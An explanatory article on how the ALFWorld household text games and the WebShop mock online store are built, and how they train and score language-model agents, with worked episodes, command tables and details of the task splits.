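# ALFWorld and WebShop: how two text-based environments train and test AI agents, and what success in them measures

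## Agents, rewards and simulated environments

ALFWorld and WebShop are simulated environments in which researchers train and test AI agents. ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household chores into text games in which the agent reads a short description of a room and types commands such as "open fridge 1". WebShop (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a mock online store, built from 1.18 million real product listings, where the agent has to find and buy something that fits a shopper's written request. Researchers still use both to compare ways of training language models to act. *Back to the Definition* (2026), a paper on one such training method, includes prompts for each.

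In this field, an agent is a program that repeatedly reads an observation and chooses an action to reach a goal. Today the program is usually a language model. The environment is a simulated world that receives each action, changes in response, and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent did.

### One chore from start to finish

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a short example of this loop. The ALFWorld task is to "put a clean lettuce in diningtable" (the games write object names as single words). The opening observation lists 29 places in a kitchen, including thirteen cabinets, a fridge, a sink and a dining table, but not what they hold. The agent goes to the fridge, finds it closed, opens it and sees a cup, an egg and two potatoes. It then goes to the dining table, where the observation lists sixteen objects, and takes a lettuce.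 It goes to the sink, cleans the lettuce, returns to the table and puts the lettuce down, completing the task with its eighth command.

An episode is one whole attempt at a task, from the first observation until the agent succeeds (or, in WebShop, makes a purchase) or reaches a step limit. Shridhar and colleagues set ALFWorld's limit at 50 steps. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, which here is a neural network. The policy is written $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, the probability of taking action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far.

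Success rate is the share of episodes that fully meet the goal. One of ALFWorld's test sets has 134 games, so an agent that finishes 67 of them has a success rate of 50%. An agent that finds the lettuce, washes it and then runs out of steps counts as a failure, just like one that makes no progress. In WebShop the reward ranges from 0 to 1, and only a purchase with a reward of 1 counts as a success.

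### What the agent cannot see

The simulator keeps a complete record of the kitchen, called the state, which includes where every object is, which doors are open and what is clean. The agent never receives the state. It gets only a few lines about the place where it is standing and the effect of its last command. Researchers call this partial observability.

The agent therefore has to search. The lettuce could have been in several places, and only general knowledge about kitchens makes the fridge a better first guess than the toaster.

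The agent also has to remember what it has seen and done. When it returns to the dining table with the clean lettuce, the observation lists only what is on the table. It doesn't show that the agent is holding a lettuce or that the lettuce is clean, so an agent using only the latest observation would have no particular reason to put anything down. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, make the same point with a locked blue chest. The chest looks the same whether or not the agent passed a blue key two rooms ago, but the right next move depends on whether it did.

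The usual remedy for a language model is to include some history in its prompt. *Back to the Definition* uses an ALFWorld template that contains the task, the number of steps taken, the most recent observations and actions, the current observation, and the admissible actions, which are the commands valid at that moment. The list of admissible actions helps considerably, because the agent only has to pick from it instead of searching all possible word strings, very few of which do anything.

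### Reward that comes only at the end

In the lettuce episode, the first seven commands bring no reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) defines this kind of setting by two conditions: the agent receives a reward only at the end of the episode, and the reward is high for only a small fraction of possible trajectories and uniformly low for the rest. ALFWorld meets both conditions. WebShop meets the first, since the agent receives its only reward when it clicks "buy". But WebShop gives partial credit for a partly correct purchase, so its rewards are somewhat less rare.

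A rough calculation shows why this makes learning hard. The shortest solution to the lettuce task takes six commands, because the trip to the fridge was unnecessary. If thirty commands are valid at each step and an untrained agent picks among them at random, its chance of choosing those six in order is one in 30⁶, or one in 729 million. Having fifty steps allows for detours and improves the odds, but success would still be very rare, and an agent that never succeeds gets no information about what success requires.

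In this successful episode, the agent receives one reward for eight commands, although two of them (walking to the fridge and opening it) contributed nothing. Much of the recent research on these two environments is about credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions caused the result.

A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent aims to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from zero. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.70 on the eighth command and about 0.08 on the fiftieth. Discounting therefore favours quick solutions, but it does not show which steps were wasted.

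A designer can also add rewards along the way. Côté and colleagues' software can track a sequence of commands that would win the game from the current state. It can then give a positive reward when a command shortens that sequence and a negative one when a command lengthens it. This works because the software has access to the full state and the winning conditions, which nobody has in a real kitchen.

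### Copying, trial and error, and prompting

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy the actions of a human or a programmed expert. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the policy learns from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations. This avoids the sparse-reward problem, since every step comes with a correct answer, but the demonstrations cover only the situations the expert encountered. Liu and colleagues saw the effect of this in a web task where the agent has to tick certain boxes and press "Submit". An agent that first copied demonstrations and then practised by trial and error succeeded 98% of the time in a version with up to six boxes, and 0% of the time in a version with five to twelve. It tended to press "Submit" too early, probably because that click appeared in every demonstration while the choice of boxes varied. One fix is to let the learner act and have the expert supply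 the right action in each situation the learner reaches. Shridhar and colleagues trained their ALFWorld agent this way, with a method called DAgger, and it did better than an otherwise identical agent that copied fixed demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrations. The agent attempts tasks, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), describes the basic method. Training subtracts a baseline $b$, such as the average reward, from the reward $R$ of an attempt, and shifts the probabilities of the chosen actions in proportion to the difference, $R - b$, which is called the advantage. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and a quarter of attempts succeed, a success has an advantage of 0.75 and a failure one of −0.25. If every attempt fails, every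 advantage is zero and the policy does not change, which is the sparse-reward problem. The survey also separates this kind of training from earlier RL on language models, where an episode was a single step in which the model gave one response to one prompt and received one score. ALFWorld and WebShop require many dependent steps under partial observability. The algorithms now common in both are variations on the same method that compare groups of attempts with one another.

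Prompting involves no training. The researcher gives a finished language model instructions and perhaps a few worked examples, followed by the task, and lets the model continue. The lettuce episode was one of those worked examples. In the ReAct work, Yao and colleagues gave a fixed model one or two such examples, with short written "thoughts" between some of the commands. A thought has no effect on the kitchen. It only adds text to the context, such as a note that the lettuce is now clean and should go to the table, so it also serves as a memory. On both environments, this method beat earlier agents that had trained on thousands of tasks. How much the prompted model was working out for itself is open to dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the benefit appears when the prompt writer can choose examples that closely match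 the task, which is hard to do when tasks vary.

Researchers often combine these approaches, for example by starting with imitation so that the agent succeeds at least occasionally, and then switching to RL.

### Why researchers train in simulators

Speed is the most obvious reason to train agents in a text simulation. Shridhar and colleagues measured 6.1 training episodes per second in ALFWorld's text games, against 0.9 in the matching 3D simulation, which has to run graphics and physics. At those rates, their 50,000 training episodes take a little over two hours in text and about fifteen hours in 3D. A physical robot that needed five minutes per chore would take almost six months of continuous work to complete as many episodes, not counting the time someone spends resetting the room after each one.

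An agent learning to shop by trial and error will buy thousands of wrong things, but Yao and colleagues note in their ethics statement that a model cannot really buy anything on WebShop. They limited their experiments to specific sites partly because a language model with live web access could look up private information or take harmful actions.

A simulator can also present the same task twice. Live websites change from day to day, so a score from March might not be comparable with one from June. To avoid this problem, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *World of Bits*, stored the traffic from real websites and replayed it offline. WebShop has its own search engine, which always returns the same results for the same query. Repeatability also matters for training, because comparing several attempts at a task is only informative if the task stayed the same.

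RL needs a reward for every episode, and people are too slow and expensive to score hundreds of thousands of episodes, so both environments use automatic rules. ALFWorld can check its own state to see whether a clean lettuce is on the table. WebShop uses a formula to compare the purchased product with the request. Such rules are cheap and consistent, but they reward only what the designer thought to specify. What an agent learns in a simulator may also fail to carry over to the real setting, a problem researchers call the sim-to-real gap.

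### TextWorld, ALFRED and MiniWoB

ALFWorld joins two earlier projects. One is TextWorld, software by Côté and colleagues that generates text games by the thousand. It represents a game's state as a list of logical facts (the apple is in the fridge, the fridge is closed) and each command as a rule that replaces some facts with others. This lets it check that every generated game is winnable, list the valid commands at any moment, and adjust the difficulty by changing the number of rooms or the length of the quest. Côté and colleagues saw the abstraction as an advantage because an agent can learn that opening a door leads to another room without learning to turn a knob. But a TextWorld kitchen existed only as text, so nobody could test whether a plan that worked there would also work for a machine that had to see through a camera and move around.

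*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) contains 25,743 written instructions for 8,055 demonstrations of household tasks in 120 simulated 3D rooms. The agent sees images from its own viewpoint and chooses among small movements such as turning left or looking down. To pick something up, it has to mark the object's pixels in the image. A demonstration takes 50 such actions on average. The first baseline model succeeded less than 5% of the time. ALFRED is still used to test agents. *AgentSpec* (2026) evaluates them on seven of its tasks, with up to 200 steps for each.

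In ALFRED, though, the agent receives instructions in words but cannot act in words or read what its actions did, so it cannot practise planning separately from seeing and moving. It is also hard to provide an expert to correct the agent, because the expert would have to make a new plan after each mistake, and some mistakes cannot be undone. For example, the agent might slice the only apple in a room when the task calls for a whole one. ALFWorld added a text game to match each ALFRED scene, so that an agent can learn a chore in words and then attempt it in 3D.

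WebShop's forerunner is MiniWoB, a set of small web-page tasks from the World of Bits project of Shi and colleagues. Each task is a page of 160 by 210 pixels with a short goal, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and most tasks return +1 for success or −1 for failure. Liu and colleagues extended the set into MiniWoB++, with longer tasks and more varied wording. Both sets are still in use. In *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025), the agent sees a screenshot and chooses an action type and a point on a grid, which gives it 4,096 options at every step.

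According to the WebShop paper, MiniWoB's tasks lack long chains of decisions across different pages, and its reliance on individual mouse clicks and keystrokes makes it hard to scale up in size or difficulty. In WebShop, the agent types a search query or chooses a labelled button, such as a shoe size, and it may have to go back and search again several times before buying. WebShop's 12,087 requests come from paid workers who looked at a real product and described what a shopper might want, so people wrote both the requests and the product descriptions.

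## How ALFWorld turns a household into a text game

Every ALFWorld game is based on a room in ALFRED, a 3D household benchmark. As in other TextWorld games, the software stores the room as a list of facts, updates them when the agent acts, and then describes the result in a sentence or two.

### A room as a list of facts

The facts are in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard notation for giving planning problems to a computer. Each fact states a property of one thing or a relation between two things. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of a player standing at a closed microwave that has a mug inside. With $m$ for the microwave, the list has four facts:

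$$\text{closed}(m) \otimes \text{openable}(m) \otimes \text{at(player}, m) \otimes \text{in(mug}, m)$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means roughly "and". It comes from linear logic, where applying a rule can replace one fact with another. This suits a household, where a closed microwave may be open one step later.

Every command has a rule. For a receptacle $r$, which is anything that can hold objects (a cabinet, a fridge, a table), the rule for opening amounts to this:

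$$\text{at(player}, r) \otimes \text{closed}(r) \otimes \text{openable}(r) \;\rightarrow\; \text{at(player}, r) \otimes \text{open}(r) \otimes \text{openable}(r)$$

The command works only if everything on the left is true. When the agent types "open microwave 1", $\text{open}(m)$ replaces $\text{closed}(m)$ in the list, and the other three facts stay the same. A general-purpose planning program called Fast Downward updates the list.

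A separate text generator then writes the reply. It picks a sentence template that fits the last command and the current facts, and fills in the names. Here the agent would read that the microwave is open and that there is a mug 1 in it. The mug was already in the list of facts, but ALFWorld hid that part of the state from the agent by using templates for closed receptacles that don't mention their contents.

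The number in "mug 1" only distinguishes it from other mugs in the room. Colour, size and shape do not appear in the text, so a red pencil and a blue one are just "pencil 1" and "pencil 2".

Searching can take up most of an episode. In one transcript that Shridhar and colleagues published, the opening observation lists 31 receptacles in a living room, 21 of them drawers. Checking a closed drawer takes two commands (go to it, open it), so an agent that searched every drawer would use 42 of its 50 steps. The agent also needs to remember the opening list. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) sets out ALFWorld's rules in detail so that a language model can imitate the game's replies. According to those rules, the game prints the list only once, and typing "look" in the middle of the room later returns "you see nothing".

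### What the agent can type

The table lists the commands that change something. The conditions follow Deshpande's description, except for the empty-hands condition, which *Code Models are Zero-shot Precondition Reasoners* (2023) lists among ALFWorld's preconditions.

| Command | Works if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| go to (receptacle) | the receptacle is in the room | the agent is at the receptacle |
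| open (receptacle) | the agent is there and it is closed | it is open and the agent sees what is inside |
| close (receptacle) | the agent is there, it has a door or lid, and it is open | it is closed |
| take (object) from (receptacle) | the agent is there with empty hands, the receptacle is open and the object is in or on it | the agent holds the object |
| move (object) to (receptacle) | the agent holds the object and is at an open receptacle | the object is in or on the receptacle |
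| clean (object) with (sink) | the agent holds the object and is at the sink | the object is clean |
| heat (object) with (microwave) | the agent holds the object and is at the microwave | the object is hot |
| cool (object) with (fridge) | the agent holds the object and is at the fridge | the object is cool |
| use (lamp) | the lamp is where the agent is standing | the lamp is on |

Three more commands, "look", "inventory" and "examine", return information and change nothing.

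The commands "go to", "clean", "heat" and "cool" each replace far more physical movements than the other commands do. In the 3D version, "go to fridge 1" calls a path-finding program, which finds the shortest route on a ready-made map of the room and turns it into steps forward, turns and camera tilts. Heating a mug takes one command in the text game, but with ALFRED's basic actions an agent would have to open the microwave, put the mug in, close the door, switch the microwave on and off, open the door and take the mug out, which is about seven actions even if nothing goes wrong.

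The text game lets the agent heat the mug with the microwave door shut and the mug still in its hand. *StateFlow* (2024), a method that guides a language model through a task in stages, therefore includes instructions not to open the microwave or put the object inside. A model that relied on its knowledge of real kitchens would waste steps doing both. The game also differs from a real kitchen in that only a microwave can heat things, so a pan on a stove burner stays cold. A hot mug stays hot until the agent cools it, no matter how long the agent takes to find the cabinet.

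### "Nothing happens"

If a command's conditions are not met, the game displays "Nothing happens." The agent gets the same message if it misspells an object's name, reaches for something on the other side of the room, or tries to put a mug into a closed cabinet. The message also appears when a command would have no effect, such as opening a drawer that is already open.

When a command fails, the agent has to work out what went wrong. Shridhar and colleagues found that an agent which always chose its most probable command tended to keep repeating a failed one, because the game's reply gave it no new information. They changed the agent so that after a failure it tried its next most probable commands in turn. Without this change, its success rate on the seen test games, which take place in rooms from the training set, fell from 40% to 19%. A fair part of the unchanged agent's failures therefore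 came from getting stuck on failed commands rather than from being unable to do the chores.

### Six types of chore

ALFWorld has six task types. For each game, the software picks one of two goal templates at random and fills in the object and the receptacle.

| Task type | Goal templates | Training | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | "put a {obj} in {recep}" or "put some {obj} on {recep}" | 790 | 35 | 24 |
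| Examine in Light | "look at {obj} under the {lamp}" or "examine the {obj} with the {lamp}" | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean & Place | "put a clean {obj} in {recep}" or "clean some {obj} and put it in {recep}" | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | "put a hot {obj} in {recep}" or "heat some {obj} and put it in {recep}" | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool & Place | "put a cool {obj} in {recep}" or "cool some {obj} and put it in {recep}" | 533 | 25 | 21 |
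| Pick Two & Place | "put two {obj} in {recep}" or "find two {obj} and put them in {recep}" | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The goal names a kind of object, so any mug will do if the task calls for a mug. To examine something in light, the agent has to pick it up, find a lamp, and switch the lamp on while holding the object. Pick Two & Place takes two trips, because the agent can hold only one thing at a time.

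ALFWorld leaves out ALFRED's tasks that involve slicing or a portable container, such as putting something in a bowl and then moving the bowl. It also omits ALFRED's human-written step-by-step instructions ("turn around and walk over to the microwave"), so the agent knows the goal but has to work out the steps. This makes planning harder than in ALFRED, although the commands make each step much easier. Several recent prompts still offer the agent a "slice" command, though none of the six task types needs it.

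The templates keep the language very uniform, so an agent can do well on the templated goals without having to handle varied wording or misspellings. Shridhar and colleagues also tested their agent on goals that people had written for the same chores, which contain 66 verbs and 189 nouns that never occur in the templates. These include ordinary synonyms, such as "chill" and "refrigerator", and spelling mistakes, such as "baisin".

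### Seen and unseen rooms

ALFRED's 120 rooms are 30 kitchens, 30 bedrooms, 30 bathrooms and 30 living rooms. The 140 seen games take place in rooms from training, and each game's combination of task type, object, receptacle and room also appeared in training. Only the locations, number and appearance of the objects differ, and appearance makes no difference in text.

The 134 unseen games take place in rooms that do not appear in training, with different receptacles and layouts. The task types, commands and goal templates are the same as in training, and the agent may already have seen the same pairing of object and receptacle, so these games test an agent on new rooms more than on new kinds of problem.

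The three sets contain 3,827 games in total. Papers that give this figure as the number of ALFWorld tasks include the test games as well as the 3,553 available for training.

The mix of chores also varies between the sets. Pick Two & Place is the most common type in training, at 23% of the games, and the least common in the unseen set, at 13%. Heat & Place rises from 13% to 17%. An agent that is bad at fetching two objects therefore loses fewer points on the unseen set than it would on a set with the training mix. The test sets are also small, so small differences in the scores for single task types don't mean much. One unseen game is worth about 0.7 percentage points of the overall success rate, and one unseen Pick Two & Place game is worth almost 6 points of the rate for that type.

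### Putting a hot mug in a cabinet

Suppose the task is "put a hot mug in cabinet". The agent starts in the middle of a kitchen, and the opening observation lists cabinet 1, countertop 1, fridge 1, microwave 1 and sinkbasin 1. The episode below is invented. It follows the rules as Deshpande describes them, and its final message comes from the transcripts of Shridhar and colleagues.

| Step | Command | Reply | Change in the facts |
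|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 1 | You arrive at countertop 1. On the countertop 1, you see a bread 1, and a knife 1. | the agent is at the countertop |
| 2 | go to microwave 1 | You arrive at microwave 1. The microwave 1 is closed. | the agent is at the microwave |
| 3 | open microwave 1 | You open the microwave 1. The microwave 1 is open. In it, you see a mug 1. | the microwave is open |
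| 4 | take mug 1 from microwave 1 | You pick up the mug 1 from the microwave 1. | the agent holds the mug |
| 5 | heat mug 1 with microwave 1 | You heat the mug 1 using the microwave 1. | the mug is hot |
| 6 | go to cabinet 1 | You arrive at cabinet 1. The cabinet 1 is closed. | the agent is at the cabinet |
| 7 | move mug 1 to cabinet 1 | Nothing happens. | none |
| 8 | open cabinet 1 | You open the cabinet 1. The cabinet 1 is open. In it, you see nothing. | the cabinet is open |
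| 9 | move mug 1 to cabinet 1 | You won! | the hot mug is in the cabinet |

The first eight commands earn a reward of 0 and the ninth earns 1. The agent could have finished in seven, since it found nothing useful on the countertop and step 7 failed. Neither mistake lowers the reward, but each uses one of the 50 steps, which matters only if the agent later runs out. Some researchers allow fewer steps. The ALFWorld prompt in *LifeMem* (2026), a system that lets agents reuse past experience, sets the limit at 20.

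Step 7 is a typical failure. The reply at step 6 showed that the cabinet was closed, so an agent that read it carefully would have opened the door first. After "Nothing happens", the agent has to reread that reply to find the reason.

The agent wins when the facts match the goal, which for this task means that a hot mug is in a cabinet. How the agent got there doesn't matter. If it had put the mug away cold, the game would have continued, and the agent could have taken the mug out and heated it.

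ALFRED also has a measure called goal-condition success, which gives credit for finishing part of a task. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, the goal "put a hot potato on the countertop" has three conditions: something is hot, a potato is on the countertop, and a hot potato is on the countertop. An agent that leaves a cold potato there meets one of the three and scores 0.33. Shridhar and colleagues report this measure for their 3D tests. The text game gives no partial credit, so the same agent would score zero.

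### The list of admissible actions

The text game can compute the admissible actions at each step because it has the full list of facts and the conditions for every command. Giving the agent the list of admissible actions is optional.

An agent that is not given the list has to find the right words itself. Shridhar and colleagues first tried to use reinforcement learning to train such an agent, which had to build each command from individual tokens (words or pieces of words). They estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at about 7 in 10⁴⁴, and the agent made no meaningful progress. Today's language models start from a much better position because they already write English and can follow a description of the command format. But they can still get an object's number wrong or use a verb the game does not recognise.

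The list also leaves out actions whose conditions aren't met. When the agent stands at the closed cabinet with its mug, the list contains "open cabinet 1" but not "move mug 1 to cabinet 1". An agent that stuck to the list could not take step 7 of the example, and it would hardly ever see "Nothing happens". At the microwave, the list would include "heat mug 1 with microwave 1", which shows that the agent can heat the mug there without putting it down. An agent without the list has to know these things already or find them out by trying.

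The agent still has to decide where to look for the mug, remember where it has been and act in a sensible order. These are arguably the more interesting parts of a chore. But success with the list doesn't show that the agent has learned that a cabinet must be open before anything can go into it.

The text engine supplies the list, which is not available in the 3D version, according to the software's documentation by Shridhar and colleagues. Their own agent does not use it. They first trained agents with the list, but those agents learned little about when each action makes sense and failed completely in 3D. They also tried filling in every command template with every object and receptacle, which produced thousands of candidate commands per step in some rooms.

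Researchers today use both set-ups. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) has one ALFWorld prompt with the list and one without. The prompt without it still explains eleven types of command, including "heat (object) with (receptacle)", so the agent has to work out which ones apply but doesn't have to guess the game's vocabulary.

### Changes since the first release

The software is easier to run than it was in 2020. In November 2023, version 1.6.0 of TextWorld, the engine that runs the games, added the PDDL support that ALFWorld needs, according to its changelog (TextWorld, 2023). The standard installation of ALFWorld now contains only the text games, and users must request the 3D part separately. The game's replies have also changed slightly. In the 2020 transcripts, the agent arrives at "loc 9" or "loc 25", whereas in Deshpande's account the reply names the receptacle.

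A more important change was to the command for putting things down. The original was "put (object) in/on (receptacle)", and the agent had to type "in/on" exactly, including the slash. In *StateAct*, Rozanov and Rei (2024) noticed that language models kept writing "put apple 1 on table 1", which failed. They proposed automatically converting such commands to the required form. The December 2024 release of ALFWorld solved the problem by replacing the command with "move (object) to (receptacle)".

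It is less clear whether the old wording, "put", still works. The prompt in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) warns that "put" is not supported, and *LifeMem* also insists on "move". But Deshpande describes the two as interchangeable, with the game replying "You move..." to either one. The prompt without the list in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* still uses "put". These accounts may differ because the researchers ran different versions of the software.

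This matters when comparing results because five of the six task types, covering 116 of the 134 unseen games, end with putting something down. If a version accepts only "move", an agent that learned "put" from an older prompt could find the mug, heat it, carry it to an open cabinet and then get "Nothing happens" until it ran out of steps.

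## How WebShop simulates an online store

ALFWorld's software uses templates to generate the text an agent reads, but most of the text in WebShop comes from Amazon sellers, who wrote it to attract shoppers and appear in search results. One typical product title begins "Barrel and Oak - Aluminum-Free Deodorant, Deodorant for Men, Essential Oil-Based Scent" and continues for another line.

### A catalogue copied from Amazon

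Yao and colleagues collected 1,181,436 products from amazon.com in five categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. They searched for the names of sub-categories, such as "Women's Loafers & Slip-Ons". They give the number of sub-categories as 113 in one place in their paper and 313 in another. They removed duplicates but did no other filtering.

Each product has a title, a description, an overview, a price and pictures. The text averages about 263 words. Many products also have options for the buyer to choose, such as a size or a colour. The catalogue contains 842,849 different options, but products average only 0.67 each, so at least a third have none.

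Every product also has a list of attributes, which are short phrases for properties, such as "soft sole" or "dry skin". The agent never sees these lists, but WebShop uses them to score purchases. To find the attributes, Yao and colleagues scored pairs of neighbouring words in the titles and descriptions using TF-IDF, which gives a high score to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others. They then read the 200 top-scoring pairs in each category and kept the ones that were readable and specific. They rejected "oz ml" as meaningless and "hair color" as too vague, but kept "dry skin" because a makeup product can be good for dry skin. This left 670 attributes, and the average product has 3.1 of them.

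The hidden lists therefore record what sellers happened to write, so a shoe may have a soft sole even if "soft sole" is not on its list.

### How people wrote the requests

Yao and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write the requests, which the WebShop paper calls instructions. After a short qualification task, the researchers admitted 213 workers and paid them $0.15 per request, or about $1,800 for all 12,087.

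Each job showed the worker one product from the catalogue, with its title, category, attributes and options. The worker wrote a message asking a virtual shopping assistant to buy it. The message had to mention at least one attribute and, if the product had options, at least one of those. The worker ticked a box for each attribute and option mentioned, which recorded the request in a form that a program can check. The finished request also includes a price limit, which is always higher than the product's price.

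Workers were not supposed to repeat the product's whole title, and partway through the collection Yao and colleagues added a note inviting them to paraphrase the attributes and options. Some paraphrased freely. For a sneaker with the attributes "waterproof" and "soft sole", one worker asked for something "good in rain weather" with "puffy soles". The average request is 15.9 words long.

Each request describes a product chosen beforehand from the catalogue, so it always has a known answer. The agent never has to conclude that the store doesn't sell what the shopper wants or that the budget is too low.

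WebShop's requests are built from the seller's own data. The workers who wrote them had the product listing on screen and chose from the properties it mentioned. Real shoppers often start with a need, such as darkening a bedroom that gets too much morning light, and may not know the name of the product that would meet it. In a guide for people shopping in WebShop, Yao and colleagues write that shoppers who find the options "verbatim as in the instruction" have probably found the right product. Paraphrases like "puffy soles" make the match harder to spot, but the information still comes from the listing.

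The agent can get full marks for any product that meets the request's conditions, even if it isn't the target. If the request is for a red shirt, many red shirts will do. In *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World*, a master's thesis by one of WebShop's creators, Yang (2023) points out that only 12,087 of the 1.18 million products, about 1%, have a request. The rest are there as alternatives and distractions.

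### A search engine that matches words

WebShop's search engine uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by how many of the query's words they contain, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for long texts. The engine searches the title, description, overview and options of every product and returns the top 50, ten to a page.

BM25 matches words without regard to their meaning. A search for "puffy soles" favours listings that contain the word "puffy", and a listing that says "soft sole" ranks no higher for having a similar meaning. Quotation marks and other tricks from commercial search engines don't work. The guide for human shoppers says that "you need to hack the search engine a little bit". For example, if the request is for a size 9.5 rubber-soled hiking shoe in lightweight vinyl acetate, the guide recommends trying one shorter query after another until the results look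 promising.

Pasting the request into the search box works badly. When Yao and colleagues tried this, the target product appeared on the first page of results nearly a third of the time, but more than half the time it was not among the 50 results.

This is less serious than it sounds, because another product in the results may also satisfy the request. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that had access to the hidden attributes and the scoring formula. It checked every product in the results with every combination of options, then bought the highest-scoring one. It made a perfect purchase for 85.4% of the test requests when it used the raw request as its query, and for 87.8% when it used a human expert's last query for the same request. By this measure, a better query helps only a little, and choosing among the results is most of the difficulty. But the estimate seems to depend heavily on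 how the program handles options. An appendix to Yang's thesis describes a similar program, without mentioning combinations of options, and reports success rates of 52.6% with the raw request and 61.0% with the expert's last query. If those figures are more accurate, the search engine is a much bigger obstacle.

The share of the store that the search results cover also depends on the size of the catalogue. Fifty results are 5% of a store with 1,000 products, but about 0.004% of the full catalogue. The software loads only 1,000 products by default, according to the documentation by Yao and colleagues, and some researchers use such reduced versions.

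### Four kinds of page, two kinds of action

The store has a search page with a search bar, results pages that list products, an item page for each product, and item-detail pages with further information such as the description. The agent can search only on the search page and choose buttons only on the others. (The software calls choosing a button "click".)

| Page | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
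| Search | search for any text | the first results page opens |
| Results | choose a product | its item page opens |
| Results | choose "Next" or "Prev" | another page of results opens |
| Item | choose an option | the page stays open with that option selected |
| Item | choose "Description" or "Overview" | an item-detail page opens |
| Item | choose "Buy" | the episode ends and the agent receives its reward |
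| Item-detail | choose "Previous" | the item page opens again |
| Any page but Search | choose "Back to Search" | the search page opens |

The software can give the agent a list of the buttons on the current page. This list resembles ALFWorld's list of admissible actions but gives the agent less new information, because the buttons already appear in the page's text. The software doesn't list possible search queries, so the agent has to write its own.

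The store has two views. The HTML view is an ordinary web page, with pictures, that a person can use in a browser. The simple view keeps only the page's text and marks which pieces are buttons. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the human shoppers used the HTML view, while all the models used the simple view for both training and testing. An agent could also learn from the pixels of the HTML view, as in World of Bits, but Yao and colleagues thought this would make the actions too low-level. The simple view is also useful because a short program can translate a page from a real shop into the same format.

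*ArCHer* (2024), a method for training language-model agents with reinforcement learning, includes a prompt that shows an item page as text. The request is for a 3-ounce bottle of bright citrus deodorant for sensitive skin, for under $50. The page lists five scents and three sizes, followed by the title and buttons for the description, features, reviews and purchase. Two of the sizes are "3 ounce (pack of 1)" and "3-ounce (2-pack)", so the agent has to work out that "a bottle" means the first. Reading the description would take another action, but the agent in the example can already see from the title that the deodorant is safe for sensitive skin. It selects the scent and size, then buys the product.

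### Buying blackout shades

A longer episode from Yao and colleagues shows why a shopper might search twice. The shopper, a person with the same actions as an agent, must find white blackout shades that are easy to install and measure 66 inches wide by 66 inches high.

| Step | Page | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | search: "66 inches in width and 66 inches in height white shades" |
| 2 | Results | choose a product by CALYX |
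| 3 | Item | choose "Back to Search" |
| 4 | Search | search: "66 x 66 blackout shades" |
| 5 | Results | choose a product by Milin |
| 6 | Item | choose the size 66"w x 66"h |
| 7 | Item | choose "cordless bottom up-blackout-white" |
| 8 | Item | choose "Buy" |

The first query follows the wording of the request and leads to a product that the shopper rejects. The second query adds "blackout" and drops "inches", "width" and "height". Yao and colleagues explain that sellers often abbreviate these last three words to symbols and single letters, so the full words are little help in finding the right listing.

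At step 7, the shopper has to notice that one option covers the mechanism, the fabric and the colour. The shopper never opens an item-detail page to check whether the shades are easy to install, and so either saw this in the title or guessed. The purchase earns a reward of 1.

Given the same request, an agent that Yao and colleagues had trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning took three actions. It searched for shades "65 inches in width", which was the wrong number, then opened one product and bought it without selecting any options. It received a reward of 0.2.

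Even expert shoppers typed just one query in about three quarters of their attempts at the test requests. They went through more pages than the agent, though, averaging 11.3 per episode compared with its 4.5.

### Training and test requests

Yao and colleagues divided the requests into 10,587 for training, 1,000 for development (adjusting settings and choosing between versions of a model) and 500 for testing. Each test request therefore accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the success rate. The test requests are numbered 0 to 499 in the software, and later researchers have kept the same test set. In *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*, for example, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025) test their agent on these 500 requests and improve it using examples from the development set.

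All three sets come from the same distribution. The test requests cover the same five categories, came from the same writing process and use the same store and search engine. WebShop has no counterpart to ALFWorld's unseen rooms. If an agent learns during training that short queries work well in this search engine, or that sellers in this catalogue write sizes in a certain way, that knowledge will be just as useful in the test. A good score therefore shows that the agent can handle new requests in a familiar store. Yao and colleagues suggest that later work could hold back whole product categories for testing, but in 2022 even the easier split was difficult for their models.

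### Limits that the designers point out

Yao and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the requests. Some attributes, such as "easy to use", are so generic that they hardly narrow the search. An agent that searches for an unusually specific option, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)", may find the product from that alone and ignore the rest of the request.

The product pictures hardly matter because both the requests and the scoring use only text. When Yao and colleagues trained an agent without them, its average task score went from 60.6 to 60.3 and its success rate from 29.0% to 28.4%, which is well within the variation between training runs. The guide for human shoppers includes a warning against relying on the pictures, because a pair of socks that is plainly blue in its photo doesn't count as blue unless it is described as blue in the text.

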